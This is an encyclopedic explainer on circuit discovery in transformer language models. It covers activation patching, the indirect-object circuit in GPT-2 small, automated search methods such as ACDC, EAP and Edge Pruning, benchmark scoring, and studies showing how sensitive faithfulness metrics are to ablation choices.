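# The limits of circuit discovery in neural networks

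## What a circuit is and how researchers search for one

Circuit discovery is a set of techniques for explaining a behaviour of a neural network by finding the small part that produces it. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research in which people study a trained network's internal signals to work out what algorithm it runs. Training adjusts a network's weights automatically, sometimes billions of them, and nobody decides what any single weight is for. Researchers who want to know how a language model finishes a certain kind of sentence therefore have to examine the inside of the trained model.

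Whole models are too large for a person to study piece by piece. Researchers hope that one narrow behaviour uses a small enough part of the model to be studied this way. They found the first circuits by hand, and since 2023 they have also used algorithms to search for them. Nearly all of this work concerns transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models.

### Inside a transformer

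A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It first turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) that encodes the token and its position in the text. This vector is the start of that position's residual stream, a running total that each component of the model reads from and adds its result to. At any depth, the stream is the starting vector plus everything that earlier components have added.

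Attention heads move information from one position to another. At each position, a head computes three vectors from the stream, called the query, key and value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and turns the matches into weights that sum to one. These weights determine how much information the head takes from each position. The head then uses them to average the values, which contain the information to be copied, and writes the result into the stream at the current position. Researchers say that a head "attends" to the positions with large weights.

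The other components are MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks, which consist of neurons and work on one position at a time. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, passes it through a simple non-linear function, and adds a fixed vector, scaled by the result, to the stream.

After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher probability, and the difference between two tokens' logits determines the odds between them. For instance, a difference of 3.56 means odds of about 35 to 1.

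Much of the circuit literature concerns GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers, each containing 12 attention heads and one MLP block. Researchers favor it in large part because it is tiny by current standards.

### Nodes, edges and circuits

To search a model for a circuit, researchers first represent it as a computational graph. The nodes are the model's parts, usually attention heads and MLP blocks, and an edge runs from one node to another if the second reads the first's output. Because the residual stream is a sum, a component in layer 10 reads layer 2's output as directly as layer 9's, so each component has an edge to every later one.

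GPT-2 small has 158 nodes, counting the 144 heads, the 12 MLP blocks, the input and the output. Each head has separate incoming edges for its queries, keys and values, which brings the total to 32,491 edges (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024, *Have Faith in Faithfulness*).

A circuit is a small subgraph of this graph that researchers propose as the mechanism behind a given behaviour, meaning the computation the model actually performs to produce it. The algorithms below find the subgraph but don't explain what each of its parts does. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) describe the usual workflow in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. A researcher first picks a behaviour, a set of prompts that bring it out and a number that measures it, then decides what the nodes will be, and finally runs experiments, the only automated step, to remove from the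 graph whatever the behaviour doesn't need.

### Activation patching

The basic experiment needs a pair of prompts. In indirect object identification (IOI), the most studied task in the field, the clean prompt is "Mary and John went out; John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". For the corrupted prompt, Hanna and colleagues change the second "John" to a new name: "Mary and John went out; Sally gave a drink to". No name repeats, so nothing in the sentence favours Mary over John. Researchers measure the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". In an invented example, this logit difference is 4.0 on the clean prompt and 0.5 on the corrupted one.

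Activation patching then takes three runs of the model, as Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, set out:

1. Run the clean prompt and store the signal that every component sends.
2. Run the corrupted prompt and store the same signals.
3. Run one of the two prompts again, but at the component under test, swap in its stored signal from the other run. Everything downstream recomputes from the altered signal.

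In "noising", the third run uses the clean prompt with one corrupted signal, which tests whether the head's information is necessary. If the logit difference falls from 4.0 to 2.6, for example, the model loses 1.4 without that information. In "denoising", the third run uses the corrupted prompt with one clean signal, which tests whether the information is sufficient. If the logit difference rises from 0.5 to 1.2, the head restores some of the preference for Mary by itself.

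Noising and denoising can give different results. If either of two heads could do a job alone, removing one changes little, so noising misses both. Denoising misses both heads when the job requires them together, because restoring only one has no effect.

The same experiment works on a single edge. The researcher changes only what one node receives from another, without changing what the sender passes to all other nodes.

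Disabling a part in this way is called ablation, and there are three common ways to do it. Zero ablation sets the part's output to zero. Mean ablation sets it to its average over a set of prompts, which keeps what is constant across them (for example, that the word is a name) and removes what varies (which name it is). Interchange ablation, also called resampling ablation, replaces the output with the part's output on another prompt, as in the example above.

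Zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may rely on the average signal they normally receive. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) found zero ablation noisy for this reason and used mean values instead. Conmy and colleagues prefer interchange, arguing that zeros and averages both push the model into states it would never reach on real text. But on two toy transformers that other researchers had compiled from known programs, Conmy and colleagues' own algorithm did poorly with corrupted signals and recovered the right circuit perfectly with zeros. According to *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for circuit discovery, switching the ablation can reverse the ranking of discovery methods.

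### The published circuit for indirect objects

Wang and colleagues found the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small by hand, and it has been the field's test case since. Across more than 100,000 prompts made from 15 templates, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. They found the circuit's 26 attention heads by working backwards from the logits with path patching, a version of activation patching that alters a head's signal only along chosen routes. For example, patching only the direct route from a head to the logits leaves out the head's influence through other heads.

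The proposed algorithm is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. The heads carry out these steps in roughly that order.

At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend back to the first "John" and write into the residual stream that this token has occurred before, and where. Induction heads at the second "John" get the same information indirectly. Previous-token heads earlier in the model record, at the word after the first "John", that the preceding word was "John", and the induction heads match on that record.

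At the last token, "to", four S-inhibition heads (S for the subject, John) attend mainly to the second "John". They pass two signals into the queries of the name-mover heads, one for the name itself and one for the position of its first occurrence. These signals steer the name-mover heads away from John. When Wang and colleagues separated the two, the position signal mattered more.

The three name-mover heads also work at the last token, where they attend to names and copy what they attend to. With John suppressed, most of their attention goes to "Mary" (0.59 on average), and they raise that name's logit. To test the copying, Wang and colleagues fed each head a range of names and checked whether each name was among the head's top five output tokens. It was more than 95% of the time for the name-mover heads, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

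Two "negative" name movers complicate this account by lowering the correct name's logit. Wang and colleagues guess that these heads make the model less confident, since training heavily penalizes confident mistakes. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name movers at once, they expected the behaviour to collapse, but the logit difference dropped by only 5%. Eight "backup" heads, most of which had seemed to contribute little, had taken over the copying. Wang and colleagues suspect the backups result from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network and so rewards spare capacity, but they did not test this.

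The explanation also leaves out the MLP blocks. Removing any single MLP block after the first layer did little harm, but removing all of these later blocks together destroyed the behaviour.

### How to grade a circuit

The usual grade is faithfulness: run the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, and see how much of the behaviour survives. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, use what has become a common form:

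faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

Here m is the measure of the behaviour, such as the average logit difference. G is the full model, C is the circuit with the rest ablated, and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. With interchange ablation, ablating everything is the same as running the corrupted prompt, so we can reuse the earlier invented values m(G) = 4.0 and m(∅) = 0.5. If the circuit alone reaches 3.3, its faithfulness is 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.8. A circuit that reaches 4.7 scores 1.2, because the ablation has removed parts that were lowering m. One that reaches only 0.15 scores −0.1, which is worse than the score of 0 for ablating everything. The score has no upper or lower limit, and 1.2 is no better than 0.8 as a grade for an explanation, because both are 0.2 away from 1.

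Wang and colleagues used a difference instead of this ratio. Their circuit scored 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, so it kept 87% of the performance.

They also saw that faithfulness can't be enough. Imagine a model with two identical circuits side by side, either of which can produce the answer. Each one alone is perfectly faithful, and each leaves out half of the mechanism. Completeness is their test for this. For any set of nodes K in the circuit, removing K from the circuit and removing K from the full model should have about the same result:

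|m(C without K) − m(G without K)| should be small for every K

In the two-circuit example, K can be all of the first circuit. Removing K leaves nothing of C, but the full model still works because it has the second copy. The gap is therefore large, and the circuit fails the test.

Minimality guards against padding. For every node v in the circuit there should be some set K such that, once K is gone, removing v as well makes a real difference:

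|m(C without K and v) − m(C without K)| should be large for some K

The IOI circuit passes this test a little weakly, since every head matters by at least 1% of the original logit difference, but some not by much more. It does worse on completeness. Random sets K revealed no problem, but a targeted search for bad sets found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the full logit difference. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the 26-head version, but was clearly less complete, so judging by faithfulness alone would have favored the worse explanation.

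### Searching by algorithm

Automatic Circuit DisCovery, or ACDC, is Conmy and colleagues' automation of the patching work. It starts with the whole graph and visits the nodes from the output back to the input. At each node it tries the incoming edges one by one. It replaces an edge's signal with the corrupted one, runs the model, and compares the predictions of the pruned graph H with those of the full model G by their KL divergence:

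D(G‖H) = Σ G(t) · log( G(t) / H(t) ), summed over all possible next tokens t

This divergence is zero when the two sets of predictions agree and grows as they differ more. If cutting the edge raises the divergence by less than a threshold τ, ACDC removes the edge permanently; otherwise it keeps it. A larger τ gives a smaller circuit. On a task where GPT-2 small must complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

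Each test runs on the graph left by earlier cuts, so the order of testing can change the result. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) confirms that it does. ACDC also tends to miss parts that work against the behaviour. For example, Conmy and colleagues recovered the negative name movers only at very small thresholds.

The search requires one test per edge. The number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes, though one later paper incorrectly calls the growth exponential. This many tests is manageable for GPT-2 small but infeasible for a model with millions of edges.

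Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces all those tests with an estimate. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, use the gradient, which tells how the output would respond to a very small change in each signal, and extrapolate to the full change. For an edge from node u to node v:

score(u→v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥL(x)

Here zᵤ is the signal from u on the clean prompt x, z′ᵤ is its signal on the corrupted prompt, and ∇ᵥL is the gradient of a loss L, such as the negative logit difference, with respect to the input of v. The researcher can score every edge at once with two forward passes and one backward pass, and then keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores.

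Syed and colleagues compared these estimates with true patching effects on a small model that completes Python documentation. The estimates correlated weakly with the true effects (R² = 0.27) and overstated them about twofold. Yet EAP matched the hand-found circuits better than ACDC did on two of their three tasks, perhaps because a rough ranking is enough when most edges have no effect.

EAP fails worst when the gradient is zero at the clean prompt, because the edge then scores zero however much a full swap would change the output. For the same reason, EAP cannot use KL divergence from the model's clean output as its loss. At the clean prompt, the two outputs being compared are identical, so the divergence is at its minimum and every gradient is zero.

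Hanna and colleagues fixed this with integrated gradients, an older technique for tracing a prediction to parts of the input. Their method, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points on the way from the corrupted prompt to the clean one:

score(u→v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/n) · Σ ∇ᵥL( x′ + (k/n)(x − x′) ), for k = 1 to n

The blended prompts between x′ and x are mixtures of the two prompts' starting vectors, which the model can process even though they aren't text. Five steps are enough in practice, so the method takes about five times as much compute as EAP, and the amount still doesn't depend on the number of edges. On subject–verb agreement ("The keys on the cabinet" followed by "are"), EAP's circuits were useless below 1,000 edges, partly because EAP scored the edge from the input to the first MLP block too low. EAP-IG scored that edge highly and avoided the problem. But on IOI, with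 the logit difference as the loss, both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits built from exact patching passed 0.8.

Edge Pruning, from Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, treats the search as a training problem. The model's weights stay frozen, and every edge gets a dial w between 0 and 1 that blends its normal signal y with its corrupted signal y′:

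input to node i = Σ [ wⱼᵢ · yⱼ + (1 − wⱼᵢ) · y′ⱼ ], summed over all earlier nodes j

Gradient descent then adjusts all the dials together to keep the KL divergence low, while a penalty pushes as many dials as possible towards zero. At the end, a cut-off sets each dial to "in" or "out". Unlike EAP, the method accounts for how edges work in combination. It needs a lot of memory because every node now receives its own version of the residual stream.

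Bhaskar and colleagues timed three of the methods on a version of IOI with 30 templates. Each circuit left out about 96.6% of the edges in GPT-2 small, and each run used one H100 processor.

| Method | KL divergence, 200 prompts | Time | KL divergence, 100,000 prompts | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 18,783 s | too slow to run | – |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 s | 3.78 | 12,260 s |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 2,756 s | 0.20 | 3,042 s |

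A model that picked one of the two names at random would score 0.69, so the circuit ACDC found in five hours does worse than random guessing. The metric favours Edge Pruning, which trains on exactly this quantity, and the comparison omits EAP-IG. Bhaskar and colleagues also applied Edge Pruning to CodeLlama-13B, a model with 3.87 million edges. Using 32 H100s, they found a circuit of 1,041 edges that reached 79% accuracy on logic puzzles, against 82% for the full model. ACDC, EAP-IG and Edge Pruning all remain in use. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026), for example, runs all three.

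### Which method is best

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is the field's attempt at a common test. It fixes the prompts, a corrupted version of each prompt, and four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The tasks are indirect object identification (IOI), arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. A method must supply circuits of many sizes, starting at 0.1% of the model's edges, and the benchmark plots faithfulness against size.

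It computes two scores from that curve. CPR (integrated circuit performance ratio) is the area under the curve, so higher is better, and circuits that outperform the full model get extra credit. CMD (integrated circuit–model distance) is the area between the curve and the line at 1, so lower is better, and values above 1 count against a circuit as much as values below it. Mueller and colleagues recommend CPR for finding parts that help a behaviour and CMD for explaining the whole algorithm.

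In 2025, EAP-IG had the best average results on both measures. Its CMD for IOI in GPT-2 small was 0.03, compared with 0.75 for random circuits. For the harder science questions in Llama, its CMD was 0.22. The baselines did not include ACDC or Edge Pruning, but they did include exact edge patching where the researchers had enough compute. Exact patching did not always beat the approximations, perhaps because it required so much compute that the researchers had to use fewer prompts. Circuits made of whole nodes did badly, since including a node means including all its outgoing edges.

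Later entries improved on this by combining methods. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which one team averaged three attribution methods with a run of Edge Pruning that started from EAP-IG's scores. For IOI in GPT-2 small, this raised CPR from EAP-IG's 1.85 to 2.43. Another team discarded edges whose scores changed sign between samples of the prompts. Over nine combinations of model and task, its CMD was better than EAP-IG's in three, each time by 0.01, the same in three and worse in three. The worst result was on multiple choice in Llama, where CMD rose from 0.14 to 0.45.

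The largest improvement came in September 2026 with *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), which trains a ranking of components directly. Each training step picks a random circuit size, keeps the highest-ranked components, ablates the rest, and adjusts the ranking to preserve the right answer. The paper reports first place on the MIB leaderboard, with an average CPR of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up.

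But a circuit that matched the model exactly at every size would have a CPR of 1, so a score of 5.6 means the circuits favour the right answer several times more strongly than the model does. Arora and colleagues themselves list this as a flaw of CPR, along with the heavy weight it gives to large circuits. A month later, in *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) compared those circuits with ones from their own method, JuntaLearner, which looks for sets of components whose joint removal destroys the behaviour. They added up 1 − CMD over the benchmark's twelve combinations of model and task, so a perfect score would be 12. JuntaLearner got 9.1, and Matryoshka attribution, the leaderboard's winner, got 1.0. Matryoshka attribution still recovered the behaviour with smaller circuits, but CMD is the better guide for anyone who wants an explanation of the model.

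### What the search takes for granted

All of these methods return a circuit, even if the model contains nothing that should be called one. Whether the circuit is meaningful depends on assumptions that the search doesn't test.

Circuit searches assume that the model handles every prompt of a task in the same way. The attribution methods score each edge on each prompt and then average the scores, and Rai and colleagues point out that no step tests whether the prompts share a mechanism. They deliberately mixed two tasks, using half addition problems and half questions about which object is in which box. A circuit for either task alone failed on the other, but the search on the mixture still returned a single circuit, with a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes. A researcher could not have told from those scores that the circuit contained two mechanisms.

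The researcher also chooses the nodes before the search starts. If one attention head does several unrelated jobs, a graph whose smallest unit is the head cannot separate them. Some researchers therefore use single neurons, as in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026). Others use transcoders, which approximate a layer with more interpretable features, and draw an attribution graph of those features for one prompt at a time. Finer units make the graph larger and introduce their own errors.

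The search methods also assume that the circuit is small. The threshold, the number of edges to keep and the sparsity penalty all favour a small circuit, so finding one is weak evidence that the mechanism is small. Conmy and colleagues tried the search on "reset" networks, which had lost what they learned in training. ACDC did much worse on these than on the trained model, as it should. Two rival methods could still find subgraphs that scored well under zero ablation, which suggests that they can find circuits that don't exist.

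Finally, an ablation is supposed to remove one part and leave the rest of the computation unchanged, but removing the name movers causes the backup name movers to compensate. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured how much of the IOI behaviour disappears when they patch each group of heads. The backups scored 0.74 and the name movers only 0.14. When the researchers also held later components at their normal values so that they couldn't compensate, the name movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60. This precaution doesn't always help. When the researchers built it fully into their search, the resulting circuits got worse on GPT-2 small and on Llama.

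## The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 under different tests

Wang and colleagues found that their IOI circuit kept 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference. That result comes from one experimental set-up, and other researchers could reasonably have chosen another. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) tried several set-ups and found that changes that seemed like technicalities altered the score substantially.

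### Six choices behind one score

Anyone who tests a circuit by ablation has to make at least six choices:

| Choice | Options | Wang and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the parts | Layers, attention heads, MLP blocks, neurons, features | Attention heads |
| What to ablate | Nodes, edges, or whole paths from input to output | Nodes |
| Replacement signal | Zero, random noise, an average, the signal from another prompt | An average |
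| Token positions | Treat all alike, or keep a part only where the circuit uses it | Only where the circuit uses it |
| Direction | Destroy information in a clean run, or restore it in a corrupted run | Destroy |
| Target | The circuit, or everything outside it | Everything outside it |

Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six choices. The differences can matter even when two tests sound alike. For example, researchers have measured faithfulness both by ablating everything outside the circuit during a clean run and by restoring the circuit's clean signals during a corrupted run. In the first test, information about the clean prompt can reach the output only through the circuit. In the second, some of that information can also reach the output through edges outside the circuit.

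### How the scores moved

Wang and colleagues describe their circuit as a set of heads and the connections between them, but they ablated only heads in their test. Keeping two heads also keeps any direct connection between them, whether or not it belongs to the published circuit. Miller and colleagues ablated the unlisted connections as well. When they used average signals as replacements and followed the circuit's own token positions, the median prompt scored well over 100%. Taken together, the unlisted connections must have been reducing the model's preference for the right name.

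This result is awkward because the edge test best fits Wang and colleagues' description of the circuit. The circuit they described prefers the right name more strongly than the model does, so it matches the model less closely than one would expect from the 87% figure.

The score was lower when Miller and colleagues replaced signals with those from another prompt instead of with averages, although the difference was statistically significant only when they ablated nodes. Treating all token positions alike also lowered the score. The circuit did better when the repeated name came first ("John and Mary … John") than when it came second. The score rose steadily with the number of prompts used to compute the average signals, of which Wang and colleagues had used about seven per template.

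Even with all these settings fixed, the circuit matched the model much better on some prompts than on others. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and scores on a few prompts were in the tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues worry that a circuit can have a good average because it overshoots on some prompts and undershoots on others, and they recommend reporting the worst case too.

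Miller and colleagues found similar sensitivity in two other published circuits. One is the "docstring" circuit, from a four-layer model that completes Python documentation with the name of a function's next parameter. Its score under edge ablation was much better with average signals than with signals from another prompt. The score also fell sharply when they kept each part of the circuit only at the token positions listed for it, which suggests that the model does relevant computation at positions the published circuit omits.

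The other circuit is in Pythia-2.8B, a larger language model, and recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. Switching from averages to corrupted signals cut the circuit's accuracy to zero. Part of that drop comes from the test itself, because the corrupted prompt always names an athlete from a different sport. Its signals therefore promote a wrong answer, whereas averages leave the model to guess among three sports. The original researchers were also looking for where the model recalls the fact, not for a complete circuit, so the zero accuracy doesn't refute their findings.

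These experiments changed only a few choices at a time; later researchers crossed thousands of combinations.

### The ablation partly defines the task

Some of the six choices have a right answer. Miller and colleagues say that a circuit specified as edges should be tested on edges, and one specified at particular token positions should be tested at those positions. But they see no generally correct replacement signal, because the task the circuit must perform depends on the signal.

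Their clearest example is one of the two compiled toy transformers on which Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC. The Tracr compiler produced it from a program that outputs, at every position, the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. One edge in the model runs from the input to an attention head and carries only the tokens' positions. These are the same for every prompt, so replacing the edge's signal with the one from another prompt changes nothing, and the circuit doesn't need the edge. Replacing the signal with zero removes the position information, so under that test the circuit needs the edge.

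This explains why ACDC recovered the compiled circuits with zero ablation but not with corrupted signals. Conmy and colleagues graded both searches against the circuit that zero ablation requires. When Miller and colleagues instead graded the corrupted-signal searches against the circuit that corrupted signals require, ACDC recovered it perfectly. Two other search methods also did, after Miller and colleagues adapted them to remove edges instead of nodes.

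The choice of ablation determines whether the IOI task includes predicting that a name should come next. Zero ablation removes this information, so the circuit has to include the components that compute it. Mean ablation over IOI prompts preserves the information, so the circuit only has to select which name. Mean ablation over ordinary web text would remove most of it. Mean ablation therefore defines a task only once the researcher specifies which prompts were averaged.

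This is a good argument against treating any published circuit as the ground truth for a search that uses a different ablation. It is a weaker defense of the IOI circuit itself, because that circuit overshoots under the kind of ablation Wang and colleagues chose, and its scores vary widely between prompts even when the ablation is fixed.

### Statistical tests with a pass mark

It's hard to judge whether 87% is good without a comparison. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) defines three properties of an ideal circuit and presents a statistical test for each. The circuit should perform as well as the model, the model should lose the ability when the circuit is removed, and no edge should be redundant. Wang and colleagues had similar aims, but their tests for completeness and minimality require a search through sets of nodes. Shi and colleagues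 instead compare the circuit with the full model or with random alternatives.

Each test starts from a null hypothesis that favours the circuit, and the circuit fails if the data contradict it.

The equivalence test counts how often the circuit gets a better score than the model. If Δ is the circuit's score minus the model's on a random prompt, the null hypothesis is

|P(Δ > 0) − 1/2| < 0.1

so the circuit should win somewhere between 40% and 60% of the time.

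For the independence test, Shi and colleagues knock out the circuit and score the rest of the model. The null hypothesis is that these scores are statistically independent of the full model's scores on the same prompts. If the two sets of scores are still related, some information about the task remains outside the circuit.

The minimality test measures how much the circuit's score changes, on average, when an edge is removed. To estimate the change from removing an irrelevant edge, Shi and colleagues add a random path to the circuit and remove one of the new edges, repeating this thousands of times. The null hypothesis for each original edge is that removing it changes the score more than removing a random edge does in over 90% of comparisons. The circuit fails the test if this hypothesis is rejected for even one edge.

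The tests covered two circuits that Tracr built into models and four that researchers had discovered in trained models. The discovered circuits were IOI, docstring, greater-than (which completes a war's end date) and induction (which continues a repeated phrase as it continued the first time).

| Circuit | Origin | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr, proportion of x | Built in | Pass | Pass | Pass |
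| Tracr, reverse a sequence | Built in | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Discovered | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Discovered | Fail | Fail | Unclear |
| IOI | Discovered | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Discovered | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The docstring entry is unclear because the paper's main results list the circuit as minimal, but an appendix reports that fewer than half of the circuit's edges differ significantly from random ones.

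The built-in circuits show that a circuit can pass, at least in a tiny model compiled from a program. The discovered circuits did worst on the equivalence test, where the IOI circuit beat the model on 24% of prompts and the other three on 10% or fewer. This test counts wins and ignores their size, so a circuit that was always slightly worse than the model would fail as badly as a useless one.

The 24% also looks inconsistent with the median of well over 100% that Miller and colleagues found, since a score above 100% means the circuit outperforms the model. The same circuit usually outperforms the model in their set-up but usually does worse than the model in Shi and colleagues' set-up. Both teams ablated edges, but Shi and colleagues followed the ACDC paper in using corrupted signals and not distinguishing between token positions, and both of those choices tend to lower the score.

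The equivalence and independence tests can also pass a flawed circuit, because a circuit passes when the data do not show a problem, which is more likely with little data. Shi and colleagues did not study how often their tests miss a real problem. The induction data consist of only 40 passages. In the independence test, the measured dependence was 0.001 for both induction and IOI, but only the IOI result was statistically significant.

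Shi and colleagues also ran more forgiving tests, in which the circuit only has to beat random circuits. The IOI circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. However, they could remove about 20% of its edges, starting with the least important, with little effect on faithfulness. For the greater-than circuit, the figure was about 50%.

Knocking out the circuits gave less clear results. In all four cases, removing the circuit did more damage than removing a random set of the same number of edges from outside it. But for IOI and greater-than, removing the circuit also did more damage than removing the entire model. This happened when the removed signals were replaced with corrupted ones, but not when they were replaced with zeros. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from a knockout isn't enough to judge a circuit.

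### The prompts on which the circuit does worst

Averages and win counts don't show how bad a circuit's worst failures are. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) looks for these failures in the IOI, docstring and greater-than circuits. It ablates every edge outside the circuit by replacing its signal with a corrupted one, then measures the KL divergence between the model's predictions and the circuit's. Because the circuit is compared with the model rather than with the right answer, it also has to reproduce the model's mistakes.

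For each task, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso paired each of 1,000 clean prompts with each of 1,000 corrupted ones, giving a million pairs. A clean prompt about a basketball at a house could be paired with a corrupted prompt about a drink in a garden. They also ran a version with closely matched pairs, because researchers had originally used such pairs to find these circuits (in IOI, only the names differed).

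| Circuit | Matched pairs: average | Matched pairs: worst | Mixed pairs: average | Mixed pairs: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.59 | 8.83 | 5.15 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 1.38 | 9.97 | 3.91 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | 0.08 | 0.60 | 2.09 | 5.31 |

They defend the mixed pairs by arguing that the published IOI algorithm handles only names, so the place and the object shouldn't matter. Mixed pairs are a fair test of the explanation, but they also remove information that the original ablation preserved. By Miller and colleagues' argument, this makes the task different and harder. The matched results are therefore safer evidence against the circuit as published. In those results, 99% of IOI pairs stayed below 2.49, so extreme failures are rare, but the worst pair was about 15 times the average.

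A sample can put a limit on how common bad failures are, but it can't rule out a worse failure on a prompt that wasn't drawn. With 1,049 independent pairs, for example, the sample's 99.5th percentile has a 95% chance of being at least as high as the true 99th percentile.

The circuit fails on ordinary sentences. In the worst mixed pair, Tiffany and Sean go to the house, and the prompt ends with "Sean gave a basketball to". The model's top answer is "Tiffany", and the circuit's is "them". In one of the worst matched pairs, Jacob gives a necklace, and the model correctly predicts "Stephen", while the circuit predicts "Jacob" with high confidence.

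uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso noticed that romantic objects kept turning up. The prompts used only eight objects, and when they grouped the mixed pairs by object, "kiss" and "necklace" had especially bad extremes. They suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit are dormant in most contexts and become active in romantic ones. If so, the circuit leaves out a piece of the mechanism that an average over all eight objects would mostly hide.

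They didn't look for those parts, and their lists of the ten worst pairs give mixed support. Seven of the ten matched pairs involve a kiss or a necklace, and one involves a ring. In the mixed pairs, a basketball appears as often as a kiss, and all four kisses come from one clean prompt about Erica and Justin. In all ten mixed pairs, the right answer is a woman's name and the corrupted prompt contains only men's names, so gender might explain some of these failures just as well as romance does. Chance overlaps between names may also contribute, since in three of the ten matched pairs the circuit's wrong answer also appears in the corrupted prompt.

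The docstring failures have a more obvious pattern. Seven of the ten worst mixed pairs share one corrupted prompt, which has a parameter named "file", and in most of them the circuit outputs "file" even though the clean prompt doesn't contain it. The greater-than circuit did much better, giving the same top answer as the model even on its ten worst mixed pairs.

### When a bad score comes from a small denominator

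A 2026 reply argues that the wild variation between single prompts is mostly harmless. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, point to the way the score is calculated. The formula divides by the full model's effect, which on a single prompt is how much the measure changes between the corrupted version and the clean one. If that effect is tiny, a small error becomes an enormous ratio. Two invented prompts show the problem:

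| | Full model's effect | Circuit's effect | Gap | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 4.00 | 3.20 | 0.80 | 0.8 |
| Prompt B | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 9.0 |

The gap between the circuit and the model is half as large on prompt B as on prompt A, but the circuit scores 900% on prompt B and a fairly good 80% on prompt A.

To test this, Wu and colleagues searched for a separate circuit for each prompt, so that no circuit was a compromise between prompts. In GPT-2 small, on one form of subject–verb agreement, most of these circuits had a ratio close to 1, but one was off by as much as 20. The worst ratios tended to occur on prompts where the model's effect was smallest, while the gap between circuit and model, before dividing by the model's effect, tended to grow with that effect. They found broadly the same pattern for IOI and greater-than, and in a second model, Pythia-160M. Many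 of the individual correlations weren't statistically significant. For greater-than, the gap rose and then fell as the model's effect increased, and Wu and colleagues left the prompts with the largest effects out of that correlation.

This very likely explains the scores of tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues divided the circuit's logit difference by the model's without subtracting the corrupted values, but a small denominator inflates that ratio too. A score of 10,000% means that the circuit's logit difference is 100 times the model's. The model's average is 3.56, and no circuit will reach 356, so the model's logit difference on those prompts must have been close to zero.

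The order of averaging and dividing also affects the score. Wang and colleagues divided the circuit's average logit difference by the model's average. Miller and colleagues got much higher scores when they calculated the percentage for each prompt before averaging. For prompts A and B, the ratio of the averages is 0.90 and the average of the ratios is 4.9. Wu and colleagues prefer the ratio of averages, partly because it gives less weight to prompts where the model's effect is small. But it lets opposite errors cancel. If the model's effect is 3 on each of two prompts and the circuit's is 5 on one and 1 on the other, the ratio of averages is 1, a perfect score. The average absolute difference between the two effects is 2, which would reveal the mismatch without requiring division by a small number.

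The ratio's small denominator exaggerates the circuit's failure on prompts where the model's effect is small, but in Wu and colleagues' data the circuit also leaves out proportionally more on those prompts. They found that when the effect is larger, the most important edges account for most of the increase. When the effect is small, importance is therefore spread over more edges, and a circuit of fixed size captures a smaller share of it.

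The reply addresses only part of the case against the published IOI circuit. Wu and colleagues tested new circuits they had found with a variant of EAP-IG, not the circuit from Wang and colleagues. A few extreme ratios also can't explain a median well over 100%, or a wide spread among the middle half of prompts, because outliers barely affect medians and quartiles.

It also doesn't apply to tests that don't divide by the model's effect. Shi and colleagues count wins and compare differences between scores. KL divergence doesn't use the ratio either, but it can exaggerate in another way, because it grows without limit as the circuit's probability for the model's answer approaches zero. The divergence of 14.64 for Tiffany means that the circuit gave her name a probability of roughly one in a million or less, though one in a thousand would have been just as wrong in practice.

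Neither kind of exaggeration can explain the circuit's failure on the necklace prompt. The logits that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso list imply that the model scored "Stephen" at least 3.4 higher than "Jacob", which is about its usual margin on this task. The circuit scored "Jacob" at least 6.6 higher than "Stephen".

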